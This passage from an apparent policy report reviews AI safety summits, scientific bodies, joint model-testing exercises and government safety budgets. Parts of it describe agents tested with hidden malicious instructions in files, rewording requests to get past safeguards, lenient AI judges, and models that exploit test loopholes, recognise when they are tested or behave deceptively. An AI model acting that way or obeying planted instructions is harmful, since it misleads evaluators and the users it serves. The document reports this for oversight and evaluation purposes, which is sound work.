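| Countries endorsing at the time | 28 | 10 | 58 | 90 |

The decline is steep, and document length does not explain it. Bletchley's declaration is the longest of the four, which inflates its numbers a little, but New Delhi's is longer than Seoul's and still scores zero.

The table exaggerates the drop between Bletchley and Seoul. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders dealt with safety briefly because their ministers were about to cover it in detail. The ministerial statement, which the Australian Government published alongside the declaration, contains "risk" 22 times, more than the Bletchley Declaration does. If the table used that statement as Seoul's main text, almost all of the drop would come between Seoul and Paris.

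Word counts are also a poor measure of commitment. One of the four mentions of "safety" in the Paris statement is just the name of the Bletchley summit, and "safe" is often part of a stock phrase. At Bletchley, governments used "risk" 18 times and promised very little. The count can only show which shared concerns governments were willing to endorse. By that measure, safety was a major shared concern in 2023 and was not one in 2026.

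### Was safety dropped, or was the agenda widened?

CEPA argues that governments dropped safety, treating AI as a hazard at Bletchley but as "an economic asset to win" by New Delhi. The money announced in India fits this description. IAPS puts the infrastructure pledges at over $250 billion, and they included $110 billion from Reliance Industries and $100 billion from the Adani Group, two Indian conglomerates. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

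Meanwhile, the reasons to worry about frontier AI had become stronger. In New Delhi, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that early forms of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be "a couple of years away". He called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog. The summit's declaration does not contain the word "risk", which is a strange contrast with such a request from the head of a leading developer.

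Other observers think the agenda widened to include what most countries need. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) describes a gradual broadening, in which Paris added public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. Brookings attributes the change to a widespread desire to benefit from AI and a fear of being shut out. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, calls India's emphasis on health, farming and education "a useful corrective" to a narrow focus on existential risk, but also criticises the lack of safety standards and shared research plans.

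This is a reasonable argument. Few countries have a company that trains frontier models, so most governments can do little about how developers build them, but they can influence whether AI works in local languages and whether clinics have access to it. A summit that ignored these questions would attract fewer governments, which would make it harder to reach a worldwide agreement on safety later. India also opened the event to the public, and about 300,000 people came, whereas Bletchley was a small closed meeting.

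But widening an agenda means adding topics while keeping the old ones, and "dropped" is the more accurate word for what happened in the leaders' declarations. Seoul did widen the agenda, adding innovation and inclusivity to safety, and the ministers wrote about all three. Paris did so only partly, because it kept a paragraph on safety but left out frontier risks. The New Delhi declaration left out catastrophic risks, although a sentence about them would have taken no space from health or farming. New participants with different priorities can't be the whole explanation, because 26 of the countries that endorsed the declaration had accepted such a sentence at Bletchley. The text doesn't show who wanted the subject left out.

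Safety has moved from the leaders' texts to the technical meetings around them. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, panels discussed how to test new models, and the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain, announced research grants. The shift may matter less for research than it seems, because the leaders' texts never came with money. But an official who wants a larger safety budget can no longer point to a recent promise by the minister or head of government.

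### Plans for Geneva

The Swiss government has set two priorities for the 2027 summit, whose theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". As of August 2026, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications described them as seizing AI's opportunities "as a driver for prosperity and progress for all" and fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

The host's own description brings back the word "safe", but "use" leaves out how companies build and test their models, which is where most frontier risks have to be dealt with. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes this priority more broadly, covering the conditions for reliable and responsible development as well as use. If that version guides the agenda, testing and safety research would fit easily. Neither source mentions frontier AI, research funding or a specific safety outcome.

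Fabiola Gianotti is running the preparations. She led CERN from 2016 to 2025, the first person to lead it for two full terms, and knows well how rival countries can fund a laboratory together. Her tasks include shaping the summit's scientific and strategic direction, bringing in senior participants and advancing "potential initiatives and outcomes". Her appointment has drawn attention to a Swiss proposal for a "CERN for AI", though such an institution is not among the published priorities.

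The organising budget is about 6 million francs. According to ICTjournal, sponsors may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. That is a sensible precaution after two summits at which investment announcements were so prominent. The department responsible for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, with help from the departments for foreign affairs and for the economy, education and research.

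The Swiss government has kept the framework open so that it can respond to new developments in AI. It also plans preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. These events are the obvious place to propose a safety outcome, or changes to how the summit series works, before officials begin negotiating the text.

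## Why does the summits' attention to safety shift, and can it be made steadier?

Switzerland could choose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" because the host sets the summit's theme. Velasco and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that each summit's focus had "largely followed the host country's national priorities", and this is still the best-documented reason for the shifts in attention to safety.

Hosts pay for the event and want something in return. The Swiss government's press release *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) lists benefits including a stronger Swiss position in digital policy and a bigger role as a centre for AI research. India had more pressing reasons, as Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes its government seeking business for a technology sector that automation may threaten. Britain had expertise in frontier safety when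 it hosted, but Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that later hosts might have less.

The host's freedom explains why the subject can change easily, but not why it kept moving away from safety, because a host that cared about frontier risks could have used the same freedom to return the summits to them.

Wider participation is a common explanation for the summits' shift away from safety. Chatham House argues that membership has "bloated" since 2023, so that safety now competes with promises to spread AI faster. There is some evidence that governments have other priorities. The United Nations collected over 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries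 develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. But it does not separate the countries that attended Bletchley from the rest, and nobody has shown that newcomers pushed safety out of a summit text. The timing also counts against wider participation as the main cause, because Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda with almost the same countries as Bletchley.

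Changes of government probably mattered too. Britain changed government in July 2024, and Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser who had led work on the Bletchley summit, left his post that month. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, which *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) associates with "deregulatory fever" and "anti-safety narratives". But France's plans were already broad by then. Velasco and colleagues' memo, written before the summit, describes French workstreams on the future of work and on innovation and culture. The new American government may have influenced the wording of the Paris statement, but it can hardly have caused the wider agenda.

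Nobody has the job of following up old pledges, either. DFRLab points out that the New Delhi declaration came with no accountability mechanism, and the earlier declarations had none. We can only infer that this lets pledges lapse, but the inference is strong for the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul wanted ready for Paris, because when France prepared a statement without them, no official had a duty to ask where they were. The companies' promise to publish safety frameworks did better, probably because it had a deadline and named signatories whom outsiders could check.

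Follow-up is also getting harder because the gaps between summits have grown. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, while Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it will double two to four times in those sixteen months.

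### The Oxford proposals

Velasco and colleagues want the governance of the most advanced AI to be the summits' one permanent subject. They would split each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover advanced AI and bring together the governments of countries with strong AI industries, leading researchers or relevant regulation. They suggest fifteen countries, including the United States and China, and the EU as members. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover uses of AI in the public interest, with the host choosing the topics. Any political declaration would concentrate on Track 1.

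Velasco and colleagues recommend that a small core staff stay on from one summit to the next and work alongside the host's team. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a "troika", following a multi-year roadmap that a committee of Track 1 members would keep up to date. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier commitments and prepare the next ones. The proposal also includes regular contact with the United Nations and the Network of safety institutes.

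In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues again argue for the two tracks, the secretariat, the shared agenda and the technical meetings. The clearest progress they report is that governments have announced hosts through 2028.

| Proposal from January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two tracks, one reserved for advanced AI | Governments have not adopted it |
| Core staff who stay on between summits | The secretariat is still ad hoc |
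| Successive hosts plan the agenda together | Hosts still drive the agenda, although the United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva |
| Technical and ministerial meetings between summits | Not a regular part of the series; Switzerland plans open preparatory events |
| Members choose hosts two years ahead from competing bids | Hosts are known through 2028, but they volunteered |

The early announcement is useful because the United Arab Emirates will have about two years to prepare and can learn from Geneva as co-chair. Switzerland's preparatory events are a weaker substitute for what the memo recommends, because participants can suggest ideas but ministers do not have to come and explain what happened to their last promises. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, was therefore premature in using the heading "Formalizing Global AI Summit Series" in *The Annual AI Governance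 Report 2025* (2025).

Swiss officials may go further. *Collective Stewardship* (2026), Global Network Initiative's account of a May 2026 workshop, records that they wanted continuity and were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating other forums. Reed Schuler and Lucia Velasco, who co-wrote the update, now run a university programme that offers governments help with handovers, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*. The programme could preserve some knowledge between hosts, but only if the hosts want the help. It also gives Schuler and Velasco a professional interest in the problem they diagnose.

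### Would excluded countries accept a small safety track?

Bletchley and Seoul already had something like two tracks, because a smaller group of leaders met separately from the ministers and agreed on its own texts. That group excluded China, as did the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly democratic group of countries that the OECD now hosts. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* argues that excluding China limited the reach of the Partnership's norms. The Oxford list avoids this mistake by including China.

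But the list has no country from Africa or Latin America. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes the Bletchley signatories as dominated by the Global North, even though they included Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. A group without any of the four would presumably attract stronger objections. The list also leaves out Switzerland, which is organising the 2027 summit. Switzerland would have been ineligible because only Track 1 members could bid to host, although Velasco and colleagues recommend neutral venues. They present the list as a possibility, so governments could easily add members, but each addition would make the group slower and less focused.

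How much legitimacy Track 1 needs depends on what it does. If its members agree to test their own companies' models more thoroughly, other countries lose nothing and get safer products. But if they write standards that everyone else must meet, the excluded countries have good reason to demand a seat. Chatham House, which also prefers small meetings, warns that such meetings can reproduce the power inequalities that already obstruct AI governance.

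The companies' place in Track 1 is another difficulty. Their knowledge would help, but the memo gives civil society groups no comparable place. Two of the memo's authors also worked for Google DeepMind, which would probably have a seat. Alanoca and Okolo describe a similar imbalance in New Delhi, where civil society groups were absent from the main discussions on the day technology executives attended.

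Many of the people who would be left out also define the problem differently. Participants from five regions in the Global Network Initiative's workshop wanted Geneva to cover frontier risks, but also biometric surveillance, the taking of data without communities' consent, and data centres' use of energy and water. If Track 2 became a place to send these complaints while the powerful countries met elsewhere, its members would have little reason to support the arrangement.

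Even a legitimate Track 1 might not make the summits' attention to safety much steadier. Under the Oxford plan, hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host with little interest in frontier risks could let the track meet and then leave its conclusions out of the main announcement.

### Would a secretariat duplicate the UN or the OECD?

A secretariat that drafted principles or organised expert discussions would overlap with existing bodies. The UN dialogue brings together all 193 member states and will meet in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. The OECD has permanent staff and already collects reports from AI developers. Latin American participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop complained that the number of overlapping processes had become a governance problem.

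No government or international body tracks the promises made across the whole series of summits. Workshop participants asked for a public register that gives each commitment a named owner and a deadline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring, but they did not want a new bureaucracy. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), which draws on a roundtable and 55 written submissions, reports similar frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation. The contributors chose to take part, so their views may not be typical, but both groups made this complaint.

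The non-profit Partnership on AI promises in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track past and future summit commitments. This would help, though a non-profit can't make a ministry answer its questions.

The OECD and the UN both have drawbacks as hosts for an official register. China is not a member of the OECD, so it might not trust a secretariat there. The UN includes everyone, but the American government has rejected global governance of AI, and the UN dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. A small independent team would avoid these problems and need not cost much. Ten people at 200,000 Swiss francs each, for example, would cost 2 million francs a year, a third of what Switzerland is spending on the main event in Geneva.

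### Lessons from the G7, the G20 and the nuclear security summits

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has no permanent secretariat, and its small administrative team changes with each presidency. Its work on AI closely parallels that of the summits. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes the OECD's reporting system for AI developers. Tanner and colleagues note that an update to this system came out in May 2026, but that the leaders' texts at the June summit in Évian did not mention the process. The leaders' attention lapsed, much as it did at the AI summits, while the technical work continued because the OECD, which has permanent staff, was responsible for it.

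The G20, a larger group that includes China and India, has the troika that Velasco and colleagues recommend. The troika helps each host pass on knowledge, but hosts still choose their priorities, and the arrangement depends on their goodwill. In November 2025, President Trump said that the United States, the next host, would not invite South Africa, the outgoing host, to its summit.

The nuclear security summits kept to their subject without a permanent secretariat. Leaders met four times between 2010 and 2016 to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and governments reported what they had done about earlier pledges. At the last meeting, the leaders adopted action plans for five existing organisations and initiatives, including the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency, to continue the work after the summits ended.

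The comparison is rough, because nuclear security is a much narrower subject than AI and no host could have turned those summits into a showcase for industry. Still, it suggests that a fixed subject and regular reporting do more than a secretariat to keep leaders on the topic. Permanent staff seem more useful for keeping technical work going when leaders lose interest.

### The case for informality

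Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' loose format with attracting heads of government. The format also let governments attend without giving up any authority, and it let companies from several continents make a joint pledge at Seoul without anyone first negotiating who was entitled to take part. Formal rules might have delayed all of this for years. According to the memo, the personal efforts of British and French leaders may also explain the early successes, and with so few summits there is no good way to separate the effect of those efforts from that of the format.

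The summits' informality may be even more valuable now, because the American government would probably not accept a secretariat with powers to monitor it. Chatham House thinks many international efforts cannot succeed without American and Chinese support, so a more formal series of summits could lose one of the governments it most needs.

Continuity can also preserve the wrong agenda. A roadmap written after Bletchley would have kept frontier risks on the programme. If India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had written one together in 2026, they might have started from the New Delhi declaration and left those risks out. The Oxford plan deals with this by fixing the subject of Track 1 in advance, but many of the governments that have dropped that subject would have to agree.

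A public register would need much less agreement. Switzerland could ask governments and companies what they have done about the promises they made at the first four summits, and publish a list of the promises and the replies before June 2027. As co-chair, the United Arab Emirates could help compile the register and update it for 2028. Governments could still refuse to discuss frontier risks, but the register would include the thresholds they promised in Seoul, with a space for them to explain the delay.

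## What do the international scientific bodies on AI safety do?

Two scientific projects from the early summits are still running: the International AI Safety Report, which governments backed at Bletchley, and the Network of safety institutes, which leaders proposed in Seoul. In 2025, researchers published a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus, and the United Nations created its own scientific panel.

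| Body or document | Who runs it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yoshua Bengio and independent writers, with a British and Canadian secretariat | Reviews of the evidence on general-purpose AI |
| The Network | Institutes from nine countries and the EU, with Britain as coordinator | Joint tests and guidance for evaluators |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers who met in Singapore in April 2025 | One list of research priorities |
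| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints | An annual report and shorter briefs |

None of the four has announced a budget for research grants.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio has chaired the report since it began. An interim version came out in May 2024, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Two short updates followed in October and November 2025, one on what AI systems can do and one on safeguards. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit.

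A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then an advisory panel reads the combined version, as do a group of senior scientists, companies and civil society organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept. Governments nominate most of the advisory panel but can't veto a finding. By contrast, the member governments of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The AI safety team can therefore be blunter, but no government has formally accepted its conclusions.

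Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The United States did not, although academics from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the text. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed it.

The second edition covers less than the first, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI, though they kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. This brings the report closer to the narrow definition of AI safety.

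Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. They also find that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often. Models also recognise more often when they are being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities until after release.

Safeguards have improved but still have large gaps. Users can sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Developers can combine several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. This is harder with open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, because users can remove the safeguards more easily and the developer can't recall the model. In 2025, several companies released new models with added safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help a novice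 make biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and parts of their account are already out of date. They describe agents as reliable on some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, which is far below what the best agents can do now. Their account of the problems with testing and safeguards is probably less dated, since the UN panel gave a similar warning in July.

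The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report consists of nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so it presumably pays much of the cost, but the amount is unclear. The money supports a review of existing research. The writers point out gaps in the evidence in each section, but they have no grants for scientists who could fill them.

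### The Network's members and its new name

The Network consists of the EU and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never been a member. India, which hosted the latest summit, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the next two, are not members either.

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and removed the word "safety" from the Network's name. In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and argued that public trust would help people adopt AI. Britain became the coordinator. The new name fits the wider move away from the language of safety, but it is also fairly accurate, because the members' joint work has always been about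 how to test models.

The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), noted that the points of agreement reflected many of the institute's own efforts, and promised to continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The United States is the only member missing from the lists of participants in the second and third joint tests, so it has influenced the guidance more than the recent experiments.

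### Three institutes test the same model

Before the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes wanted to compare their methods, not to learn whether the model was dangerous. They used public tests that were probably too easy for leading models.

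One test consisted of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore's was the lowest, at 89.9%. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and traced the difference to how much text the model could write and how the software picked out its final answer. A model that reaches the text limit before finishing can lose marks for a problem it was solving correctly. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute and 94.8% for the British one.

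A second test, of reading comprehension, included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer. This time the differences came from deliberate choices about how to question the model.

| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Four | None | None |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Instructions | Basic | Basic | Detailed |
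| Accuracy score (F1, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

If a law allowed only models that scored at least 80, the same model would pass in Washington and fail in London, even though neither institute made a mistake. Basic instructions may show what an ordinary user would get, while carefully prepared ones come closer to showing the most a model can do. For dangerous abilities, testing with careful instructions is usually more important, because a determined attacker would also prepare instructions carefully.

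The American team also tested the model in 14 languages, and it did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the team had written all its worked examples in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. Members concluded that working with native speakers could make such comparisons fairer.

### Testing safeguards and agents in several languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in February 2025, in which institutes checked the safeguards of two models in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

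The exercise also tested automatic grading, in which another AI model judges the answers. Human reviewers disagreed with this judge in almost 19% of the Japanese cases, the highest rate for any language. Most often, a tested model had given a warning and then the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. In one half of the exercise, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, for instance in a file the agent had to read. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the average pass rate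 across the languages was about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other.

An agent could fail these tests without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. The French team therefore thought a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that testers should report results for each type of task separately.

The Canadian team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, which made them look safer in Farsi. But they also failed more often at using tools in Farsi, and were less likely to finish harmful tasks they had started. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more careful, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

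Automatic grading was less reliable for agents than for conversations. According to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. In one case, a judge wrote that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

In the other half of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two models hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the text that a model could use on each attempt hardly improved its success. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. In the published detailed analysis, Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F was unaffected, but the list of key findings and the British summary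 reverse these results.

### The Network's guidance for evaluators

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which members agree. These include deciding what a test is for before running it, publishing enough detail for others to repeat it, and reporting how uncertain the results are. The pilot exercise showed how easily skilled teams can get different answers without these basic scientific practices. Members had not agreed on other matters, such as whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

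The Network, whose new name is abbreviated NAAIMES, followed in July with its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). The document covers automated tests that use existing questions, mostly tests of ability. It advises evaluators to consider whether a model may have seen the questions in training, to look for the instructions that bring out its real ability, and to check automatic grades against human judgement on a sample of answers.

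The document does not cover agents, deliberate attacks on safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or experiments on how much a model helps people with a task, though much of the evidence about severe risks has to come from these kinds of work. It also leaves out how to interpret results. NAAIMES sensibly chose automated tests because new outside evaluators will probably start with them, and its members plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

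The Network has no research fund. Each institute contributes staff and computing power from its own budget. Some governments and foundations pledged research money at the San Francisco meeting, but not as a shared budget for the Network to spend.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Bengio was one of the organisers, along with scientists from American universities and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They circulated a draft before the meeting and revised it after written comments and in-person discussions, keeping points that had broad support. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is an agreement among researchers and does not commit their governments to anything.

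It divides the field into three areas:

- **Assessment** is research on measuring how dangerous a system is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for auditing systems, and ways to make measurements more reliable.
- **Development** is research on building systems that people can trust. Developers have to specify what they want a system to do, train it to do that, and verify that the training worked.
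- **Control** is research on what to do once a system is in use, such as monitoring its behaviour and stopping it when something goes wrong.

The three areas are meant to work as successive defences. If training leaves a model with a harmful tendency, tests may reveal it before release, and if the tests miss it, monitoring may still limit the damage. This is a good reason to fund more than one area. But the document doesn't estimate the cost of its priorities or explain how funders should divide a limited budget between them.

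### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

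American opposition cannot stop the panel from publishing, but it could make the work less useful, because most of the leading developers are American and the panel cannot require them to share information.

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio cites growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and says science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

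The panel covers many more topics than the International AI Safety Report, including education, farming, human rights and child safety. The two reach similar conclusions about severe risks. Both describe the same dilemma for governments, which may respond badly if they act before the evidence is clear and too late if they wait for it. Bengio leads both projects, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

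Governments met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the panel's report as a common starting point. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department is preparing the 2027 summit, called there for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The panel will write its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue is responsible for funding research.

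### From a known gap to a funded project

The problem of models recognising tests shows the limits of what these bodies can do. Bengio and colleagues described the problem in their review. The Network's testers saw something similar when a few agents remarked that they were in a simulation, and the testers recommended more realistic tasks and tools. The researchers in Singapore made better assessment a priority. The next step is for a team to spend several years developing tests that a model cannot tell from real use, or ways to detect from its internal activity that it has noticed a test. That work requires salaries and a lot of computing power, and none of the four bodies can award a grant for it.

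Keeping scientific reviews separate from grants makes sense, because reviewers who also funded research would have to judge work they had paid for. The IPCC does not fund climate research either, but it can draw on decades of work that national agencies have funded. Research on frontier AI safety is much younger, and many of the basic methods don't exist yet. The institutes in the Network are best placed to help, since some do their own research or give grants, but they depend on what their governments provide.

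## How much do governments spend on AI safety research?

Britain plans to spend £60 million a year on its AI Security Institute until 2030, and in October 2026 it promised the institute another £120 million. Canada and the United States started their own institutes on roughly a tenth of the British amount. Figures like these are hard to combine into a world total because governments count different activities over different periods, and some pay for safety work out of much larger budgets.

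The table gives each sum in the currency the government announced it in. Most figures from outside Britain date from the launch of each programme, and later budgets may have changed them. A dash means the table has no figure, not that the government spends nothing or has published nothing.

| Country or bloc | Body or programme | Sum | Years covered | Per year | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
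| UK | AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025/26 | £66m | Staff, testing, research and grants |
| UK | AI Security Institute | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | The same |
| UK | AI Security Institute, extra money | £120m | Not stated | – | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK | Safeguarded AI | £59m | Several years | – | Grants to outsiders |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10m | Fiscal year 2024 | Up to $10m | Testing and standards |
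| US | National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m, partly private | From 2023 | – | Grants to universities |
| US | Defence research | – | – | – | Contracts, mostly on the reliability of military AI |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | C$10m | Government projects and grants to outsiders |
| EU | AI Office and Horizon Europe | – | – | – | Enforcement of the AI Act; research grants |
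| France | National safety institute (INESIA) | – | – | – | Testing by existing public bodies |
| Germany | Research ministry and information security office | – | – | – | Grants and standards |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | – | – | – | Testing guidance and standards |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | – | – | – | Testing and research |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, now also the safety institute | S$50m | From 2022 | – | Research on trustworthy technology |
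| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | – | – | Testing and advice |
| India | "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹205m | Five years from 2024 | ₹41m | Grants for research and tools |
| China | National science foundation, ministries and state laboratories | – | – | – | Research grants |

### The British institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans to 2029/30, DSIT allocates the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million, or 9% less, for each of the next four financial years (April to March). If inflation is 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices.

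The institute received just under half a percent of the £13.9 billion that DSIT had for research and development in 2025/26. The £240 million for the following four years is part of a £2 billion package for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The same package includes up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, about twice the institute's share.

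The institute had over 100 technical staff by the spring of 2026 and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). It also maintains Inspect, a free software platform that others use to run their own tests. A budget of £66 million is at most £660,000 per technical employee, far more than a salary, so much of the money presumably pays for computing power, other staff and grants. DSIT's plans give one figure for the whole institute, so they don't show how much goes to developing new methods and how much to running established tests on the latest model.

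The extra £120 million appeared in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), on 24 October, and the Chancellor included it in the Budget four days later. The Treasury describes it as an additional investment in testing, research and technical standards, but doesn't attach a period to it. (In the same announcement, research on how AI will affect jobs gets "£10 million per year".)

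The institute's yearly budget depends on the period over which it receives the money, which the government has not stated. If the money is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it all arrives in one year, the budget will triple to £180 million and then fall back. Even funding could allow the institute to hire permanent staff, while a single payment would suit a large purchase of computing power. Until the government publishes a yearly breakdown, it is safest to say that the institute should receive £360 million between 2026/27 and some unstated date.

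Actual spending is harder to find than plans. In a February 2026 memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) broke down its main areas of spending, with a separate line for the Information Commissioner's Office (£2.9 million) but none for the AI Security Institute, whose budget is more than twenty times as large. This is probably because the institute is a directorate inside the department, whereas the Information Commissioner's Office is a separate public body. The memorandum also shows that budgets can change substantially within a year. DSIT cut the amount for its Office for Life Sciences by £129 million between the original budget and the revised one, partly by transferring money to other departments.

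### British grants to outside researchers

At the Seoul summit, Britain announced £8.5 million for research on what it called systemic AI safety. This research studies the parts of society that AI affects as well as the model itself. For example, it might examine how banks or news organisations could withstand convincing fakes. Most of it counts as safety research under the broad definition, though some projects could also help with severe risks.

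The institute's Challenge Fund followed in 2025, with £5 million in grants of up to £200,000. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* lists resistance to misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems among the fund's subjects. The fund would pay for 25 projects if each received the maximum. A grant of that size can employ one or two researchers for a couple of years, but it can't buy much time on the computers needed to train large models. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a joint fund with foreign and private partners worth up to £27 million.

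Adding all these schemes to the institute's budget would be a mistake, because the grants it awards may come out of its £60 million and would then be counted twice. Part of the Alignment Project's money also comes from companies and foundations, so not all of it is government spending.

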